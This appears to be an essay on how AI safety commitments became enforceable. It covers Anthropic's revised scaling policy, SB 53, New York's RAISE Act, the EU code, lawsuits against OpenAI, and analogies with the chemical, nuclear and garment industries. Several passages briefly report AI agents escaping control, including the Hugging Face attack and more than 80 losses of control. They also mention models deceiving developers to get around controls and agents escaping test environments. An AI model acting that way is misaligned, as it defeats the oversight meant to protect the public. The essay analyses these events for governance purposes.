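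This exception matters because frontier developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of each other. If even one competitor was careless, Anthropic could probably have used the exception at about the time a pause began to hurt the company. The commitment had therefore lost much of its force long before Anthropic openly dropped it.

Using the exception would still have been awkward. Under METR's original design for such clauses, which Karnofsky quotes, a company would tell its employees, its board and the government that its development was no longer safe. That could have alarmed people who ignore ordinary safety reports. Karnofsky thinks it would have convinced no one because the evidence of danger would have been too ambiguous, and that other companies would have learned that they could abandon such promises without consequences. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it needed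 the clause, so nobody knows what would have happened.

### The argument over version 3.0

Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 safeguards remain Anthropic's own commitment, but protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which is far more demanding, became a recommendation for the industry.

The first argument for the change is about feasibility. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the models against state-backed attackers by then without a pause, possibly lasting years, or a comparable slowdown. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". Karnofsky also thinks a long pause by one company would achieve little, because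 some rivals close behind would treat it as an opportunity and the public would dismiss it as a false alarm.

He also reports feeling an "enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to find that models fell short of the high thresholds, or that the safeguards were good enough, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. If that pressure existed, a promise meant to make the company look harder for danger also gave it a reason not to find any.

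Williams and Freund came to accept much of this. They compare three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also like a new promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better and costs about the same. But Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to begin with strong ones and lower them if rivals were careless.

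Their strongest objection is that the old commitment gave Anthropic more to lose from a bad decision. Releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have been a scandal, while a Risk Report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release would probably get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments but won't publish Risk Reports.

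On a strict reading, Anthropic didn't break a promise, since it had always been free to revise the policy and had included an escape clause. But Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people saw the change as a broken promise. Few people read footnotes as closely as they read a public commitment not to train dangerous models, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That impression may have influenced people who chose to work there or argued that the company could regulate itself. A company that earns trust with a prominent promise and puts the exceptions in a footnote shouldn't get full credit for honesty when it later drops the promise.

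### What happened when a high threshold arrived

Nine months later, events tested some of these arguments. Version 3.0 had reduced the two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research to one, with roughly the same test as the higher of the two. Under the current wording, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

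Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a filing to US securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Karnofsky says that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed such a threshold would have required a pause or slowdown. The new policy instead requires Anthropic to pursue a list of goals, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

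The announcement fits Karnofsky's claim that honesty is easier when it has milder consequences. But other pressures could also explain it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits. Outsiders had also been looking at the same data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days earlier, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures, progress was 1.97 times the normal rate, just short of the doubling, and that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the doubling had not yet happened.

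Those reviews are the best evidence that the newer promises do some good. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the first report in February, had concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. When a company publishes its reasoning, critics can reject specific parts of it. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November review, and outsiders still can't see the forecasts behind the company's decision about the threshold.

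On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had slowed down anyway. It had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, but it continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, citing TechCrunch).

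A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the company's prospectus to mean that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. The delay shows that this interpretation was too pessimistic, at least about a slowdown of a few weeks. The policy is harder to credit for the delay, because it no longer required one. Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace in September, and that may have put more pressure on the company than the policy did.

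The current policy still requires a delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control, in which case Anthropic must wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first situation may seldom arise. When it does, a developer with a large lead has time to be careful even without a promise.

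In 2023 Anthropic could promise a pause without giving anything up, because none of its models was near a threshold that would require one. Suppose a company rates how much it wants to avoid each outcome, giving 50 to the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, 20 to building good filters, 40 to a six-week delay and 1,000 to a pause of several years. To avoid the embarrassment, it would build the filters and perhaps accept the short delay, but it would not accept the long pause. It would therefore have a strong reason to rewrite the promise before it had to pause, even if its managers meant the promise when they made it.

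Karnofsky's answer is to promise things that are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It records that the company had promised to build an automated system for attacking its own filters by January 2027, and judged in October that it had met the goal. But doing better isn't enough if only the more ambitious goal would prevent a catastrophe. Karnofsky doesn't think either version of the policy could keep the risk low on a voluntary basis.

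## How voluntary promises become enforceable

Karnofsky's doubts concern voluntary promises, but these can become enforceable. California can now fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. The EU lets companies use a voluntary code to show that they have met a legal duty. General laws against deception and carelessness already apply to AI companies, whatever they have promised.

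### Fines for breaking your own framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses internally. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model.

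The law lets each company decide most of what its framework says. A developer that set its threshold for biological weapons far too high would still comply as long as it applied that threshold. A company can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could therefore delete its commitment to pause and publish the justification up to 30 days later.

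Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher reported in the spring that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. In the earlier invented example, a 30-day delay cost $300 million, so a single fine wouldn't deter that company even if it were certain to be caught. Bad publicity might deter it, and so might the prospect of a court counting many violations.

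A bill analysis by the California Legislature lists a tenfold cut in the penalty among the changes that softened SB 53 before it passed. Legislators also made the risk assessments of internal models confidential and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone, so the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't qualify on that ground. It might qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but the state would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

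OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. A month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, which would cover much of what the current definition misses.

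New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York gives companies less time to report incidents, sets higher fines for repeat offenders and creates an office that can write further rules.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
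| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

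An early text of the New York bill, on the New York State Senate's website, required companies to describe their requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill itself imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final act borrows California's wording on frameworks, which does not include the "readily ascertain" test. Lawmakers thus clarified the law but seem to have dropped the rule against vague promises by companies.

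In May 2026, a New York state senator introduced a bill to fill the gap. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) would set minimum standards for what a framework contains.

### An ambiguous sentence under a binding law

Vague wording can leave compliance with such a law open to dispute. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken both the law and its own framework by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

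In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI promised to write its narrower reading, which exempts models that can't act on their own for long, into future versions of the framework. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for the report that is supposed to show such safeguards work. OpenAI therefore came close to conceding a breach if the Midas Project's reading is right, but if OpenAI's own reading is right, the requirement did not apply.

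SB 53 helps the state here by requiring courts to construe the act liberally and by limiting its good-faith exception to misleading statements, which leaves out failures to follow a framework. But a judge might still hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use.

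Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is a strength that the law doesn't prescribe specific standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good ones. Gallagher largely agrees about legislators but doesn't think the companies should write the standards instead. In American accounting, an independent expert board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Europe's approach to AI is closer to that.

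### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risks. The developers' duties are too general for engineers to work from, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025.

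Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to prove to the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No Chinese developer appeared on the list that the Commission published that August. Meta doesn't have to follow the code's particular steps, but it is still bound by the law, so optional membership is a much smaller weakness here than in the White House accord.

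Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The code is often vague too. Signatories still define their own risk tiers and explain which risks they consider acceptable. But the Commission can reject the explanation, and a company can challenge the Commission in court. This provides the independent judge that Kaplow's case for loose standards assumes and that most company frameworks lack. How well it works depends largely on whether the Commission's staff have the expertise and willingness to disagree with a developer. The public will see less than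 in California, because signatories send their frameworks to the Commission and have to publish only summaries, and only when publishing them helps to manage the risk.

### Suing over what a company said

A government can use consumer law to act against a company's false promise, even without a law on AI. It typically has to show that the company made a statement that was likely to mislead people and that mattered to their decisions. Courts usually dismiss very general boasts, such as "we take safety seriously", because no sensible customer would rely on them. A company therefore takes less legal risk with a vague promise than with a specific one, such as a claim that staff monitor every test, which can be proved false.

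On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

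The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The unfair competition claim can draw on OpenAI's promises. The nuisance claim concerns harm to rights the community shares, so Bonta could in principle win it even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That amount is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the number of violations can be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

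In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. The case is less than three weeks old, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

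Other states are using similar powers. Alabama had already issued a subpoena over the attack in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Florida has sued OpenAI for deceptive practices over ChatGPT, in what its attorney general calls the first such lawsuit by a state (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

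Under US securities law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can also hold the company liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement, even if it didn't intend to deceive them. This gives a company like Anthropic a strong reason to describe its safeguards accurately, but not to have good ones.

A promise can also matter in a negligence case, where an injured person must show that the company caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. A broken safety policy is evidence of what the company considered reasonable, but courts generally don't treat the breach as negligence in itself. Following common industry practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug owners supplied them. An AI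 company might likewise be liable even if its rivals' frameworks were as weak as its own. But nobody can sue for negligence until someone has been harmed, so negligence law can reduce catastrophic risk only if companies fear being sued later.

### The incentive to promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, it has a reason to make fewer promises. Suppose a company makes ten voluntary promises and keeps six. A law then gets it to keep 95% of its promises, but the company cuts the list to five. It now keeps an average of 4.75, fewer than the original six, so the law has made things worse. The law would help only if at least seven promises stayed on the list.

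The best evidence of this comes from Anthropic. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new law, while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor who confirmed that Anthropic followed it would therefore learn very little.

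The separation may not protect Anthropic completely. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which seems to describe the Responsible Scaling Policy too, so a court might decide that the company has to follow both. The ban on misleading statements also covers a developer's public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so even if Anthropic is free to abandon a voluntary safeguard, it can't lawfully claim to have kept it.

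The evidence from other companies is weaker. In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed "will" to "may" in its promise to update safety cases. California enacted SB 53 that month, and Google had recently signed the European code. OpenAI has promised a clarification that would adopt the narrower reading of its framework. Both changes fit the theory, but competition could explain them equally well. OpenAI and Anthropic had added their clauses about careless rivals before SB 53 existed, and Anthropic began publishing its Risk Reports after the law took effect, when the theory implies it would promise less.

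Companies may also become less candid about danger. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, which private groups can use if they have lost money or property. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's statement to investors, made that same week, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law pushes a company to disclose such risks, and the disclosure then helps the people suing it. Lawyers for a company that isn't selling shares might well advise it to keep quiet.

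Minimum standards like those in the New York bill would reduce the incentive to promise less, because a company couldn't satisfy the law with an empty document.

### Do soft rules prepare the way for hard ones?

Defenders of weak commitments often describe them as a step towards law. The standard account is *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. They call a rule hard to the extent that it is legally binding, precise and interpreted by an independent body. Softer rules are easier to agree on, restrict the parties less and let them learn before they commit. Abbott and Snidal think a soft rule can lead to a harder one, but that it is often the better choice in its own right. They wrote mainly about agreements between states and don't predict that soft rules always harden.

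SB 53 offers unusually direct support for the idea that voluntary commitments can be a step toward binding law. In the act's findings, the legislature states that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and that mandatory reporting was necessary because not all of them reported well enough. Williams and Freund likewise describe the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. SB 53 became law two years after Anthropic published its first framework.

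But by Abbott and Snidal's measures, SB 53 is hard law mainly because it is binding. It barely made the companies' promises more precise, and although a court can now interpret them, nobody inspects a company unless the Attorney General investigates. The EU's rules harden the promises more on all three measures.

California also didn't move steadily from soft to hard rules. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin 2025). A harder rule therefore nearly became law first, and the later compromise drew on the voluntary frameworks. Abbott and Snidal would expect this when the parties disagree, but it doesn't show that the frameworks made the law stronger than it would otherwise have been.

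Voluntary promises may become enforceable partly because companies already paying for a safeguard want their rivals to pay for it too. Anthropic said it endorsed SB 53 because the bill would require every large developer to explain how it manages risk. OpenAI asked for stricter rules after reporting that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also be a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought they might be necessary anyway. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold limits that problem by exempting most start-ups from publishing a framework.

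### Federal attempts to override the states

Enforceable commitments can also become voluntary again. In November 2025 Congress was considering a clause in the annual defence bill that would override state laws on AI risks. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act eight days later.

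An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but, Gallagher notes, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

If Congress adopted that proposal, companies could keep their frameworks online, but no state could use an AI law to fine a company for ignoring its framework. Bonta's suit against OpenAI might survive, because unfair competition and nuisance law apply to every kind of business, and an override aimed at AI laws might not affect them.

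## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and clothing factories

A federal override would leave American AI companies largely policing themselves. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies and clothing brands have each tried some form of self-regulation after a disaster, with very different results.

### Chemicals: codes without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The accident hurt the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except near the plants, the public didn't distinguish between companies. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

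The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices. They specified which functions companies should perform and which specialists they should employ, but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

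Responsible Care was therefore vague, optional and hard to check, but outsiders could measure one of its results because American plants must report their toxic chemical releases. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, found no significant effect, but its estimate was based only on companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership didn't speed up improvement.

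The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990, almost entirely among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. That would be a benefit, though an unusual one for a voluntary commitment. Members may also have looked worse at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

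Accidents are closer to catastrophic risk than routine pollution is, and the early record on accidents looks better. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16% but prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no such benefit between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up. It also suggests that plants follow safety rules out of self-interest, since an explosion damages the company's own plant while most of the pollution reaches the neighbours.

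The programme was slow to introduce outside checks. In 1992 campaigners phoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public, and only about one plant in ten answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the calls in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information. From 2005 an independent auditor had to certify every member every three years.

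Third-party certification made no measurable difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants. Both studies could have missed a small effect, especially on accidents, which are rare.

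Better incentives for auditors did reduce pollution in the Gujarat experiment, but those auditors measured chimney emissions and reported them to a regulator, while Responsible Care's auditors certify management practices. AI auditors would repeat Responsible Care's mistake if they only confirmed that a company has a process for testing its safeguards, without trying to break the safeguards.

The trade association's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (American Chemistry Council, 2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. Without the same figure for non-members, we can't tell whether Responsible Care contributed to the decline.

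### Nuclear power: inspectors from rival plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Within the year the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American nuclear utility joined.

INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other power companies to inspect each plant. Inspections took place about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. The visiting experts run similar reactors, so they are hard to fool, and they take useful ideas back to their own plants. The inspected plant's chief executive hears the findings in person.

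The institute also collects reports of small failures. In 1990, for instance, it warned the whole industry about a type of relief valve after problems that included wrong nozzle settings, which could disable a safety system.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the classic account of why this worked. Each company depended on the others' safety, because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Chief executives also learned each other's ratings at private meetings, and nobody wanted to have the lowest.

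Plants faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. INPO's rating of a plant affects what the plant pays the industry's own insurance company, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Devanney, a blogger who writes about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Devanney also stresses the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that makes the companies insure each other. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, today up to roughly $160 million per reactor. But the limit was only $5 million in 1979, so the companies' early enthusiasm probably came more from fear of losing the whole industry than from this law.

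The nuclear industry also had a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could fine a company or close its plant. INPO has no legal authority, but King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In its first 15 years INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed particular problems.

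In 2010 INPO's president, Jim Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill how much nuclear reactors had improved since the 1980s. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six, and output had risen from 63% to 91% of the maximum.

INPO can't take credit for all of this. Every plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protest movements and tougher enforcement. The output figure also partly reflects financial incentives. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. INPO very likely helped, since its inspections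 found specific faults and companies fixed them, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

INPO's methods also had drawbacks, including the secrecy of its reports. GAO found about twelve occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO in place of its own inspections, but in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. So even a strong private scheme displaced a little public oversight. In slides for a talk at Stanford, Ellis himself called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

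### Clothing: a binding contract beside a voluntary one

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building without examining its structure. Other auditors had certified a factory in Karachi shortly before a deadly fire there in 2012.

Clothing brands set up two rival schemes within three months. More than 200 companies, mostly European, eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with two international union federations. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

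The Accord and the Alliance both sent engineers to look for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and both required their members to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The main difference was that Accord members had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and the unions could take a brand that didn't to binding arbitration. The unions did so twice in 2016, and one brand settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. Alliance members made their commitments to each other, so neither unions nor workers could enforce them.

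The voluntary Alliance did at least as well as the Accord by the headline figures. The Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the original hazards when its first five years ended in May 2018, and around 90% by the end of that year. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed in December 2018.

These figures are hard to compare because each scheme reported its own results, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories, more than twice as many as the Alliance. Many factories supplied members of both, so the Alliance's rate includes repairs that the Accord's members had also demanded.

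In 2016 four labour groups used the Accord's detailed public reports to examine 175 factories covered by both the Accord and the Alliance. Their report, *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety*, concluded that 62% still lacked viable fire exits, and that the Alliance had rated many of the unsafe factories as "on track". The groups had helped to create the Accord and were not neutral, but anyone could check their evidence because the Accord published its findings for each factory.

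Academic evaluations don't settle which scheme worked better. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), by the economist Laura Boudreau, reports a randomised trial with Alliance brands at 84 factories. The brands enforced a local law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Compliance rose and the committees became slightly more effective, but mainly in factories that already had good managers. The trial shows that voluntary action by buyers can change conditions, but it didn't compare that action with a binding contract.

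The Alliance was also voluntary only for the brands. A factory that ignored the Alliance's inspectors could lose Walmart's orders, which may be a worse punishment than a fine. The arbitration clause matters instead for the brands' own promise to help pay, and the Alliance gave workers no equivalent.

Neither scheme caught every hazard. In 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory the Accord had inspected. The Accord's inspections didn't cover boilers at the time.

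### What differed, and which of it AI has

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bhopal, 1984 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Rana Plaza, 2013 | Rana Plaza, 2013 |
| Rules | Management practices, no pollution limits | Performance objectives above the legal minimum | Building and fire standards, with repair deadlines | Similar standards |
| Checks | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 | Regular inspections by peers | Independent engineers; detailed public reports | Engineers; less detailed public reports |
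| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | Ratings, insurance costs, referral to the regulator | Lost orders for factories; arbitration for brands | Lost orders for factories |
| Result | Members no cleaner; perhaps fewer accidents early on | Large safety gains, only partly due to INPO | About 90% of hazards fixed by late 2018 | 93% fixed by December 2018 |

Of the four schemes, only the chemical programme had no serious sanctions for companies that ignored it, and it has the weakest record. Four schemes are too few to prove that sanctions caused the difference, but the comparison fits what game theory predicts about promises that a signatory gains by breaking. AI companies now face fines in California and the EU, though not for breaking the White House accord.

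By law, an AI company doesn't have to pay for a rival's disaster. It may share the blame, as chemical companies did after Bhopal, but King and Lenox point out that an industry association can protect its members' reputations by influencing public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem. Shared liability would be harder to avoid through public relations. If six developers had to split equally any damage above $1 billion from one company's model, a $13 billion accident would cost each of them $2 billion, so each would have a good reason to monitor the other five. A true catastrophe could still bankrupt all six, so the arrangement would work mainly by encouraging this monitoring beforehand.

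In Europe, a regulator backs up AI companies' self-regulation. The nearest American equivalent, California's Attorney General, has no resident inspectors like those the NRC keeps at nuclear plants.

AI companies have many small failures to learn from, including jailbreaks and agents that escape from test environments, but they don't share them as fully as nuclear plants do. A lesson about one model also may not apply to its successor, whereas nuclear plants can use a lesson about a relief valve for as long as they use the valve.

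AI companies also compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. A utility lost almost nothing by lending its best engineers to another plant, because regulation limited competition between utilities. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This would resemble INPO's peer inspections, except that the inspectors would work for companies trying to overtake the one being inspected, so staff of an independent body would be a safer choice.

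### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Quartz (2026) describes as the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversight. Developers would fund the AI body and give it new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

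Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same template (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The accord the companies signed two weeks later includes regular meetings about standards but no body with these powers.

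Wheeler, the former telecommunications regulator who criticised the accord, had already objected to this approach that month in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026), arguing that somebody has to make sure AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. He and Blair Levin had called for an enforceable agreement on safety standards for all companies in an earlier Brookings essay, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, because otherwise some would cut corners and leave society to deal with the consequences. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, also sees only a narrow role for self-regulators, alongside public oversight.

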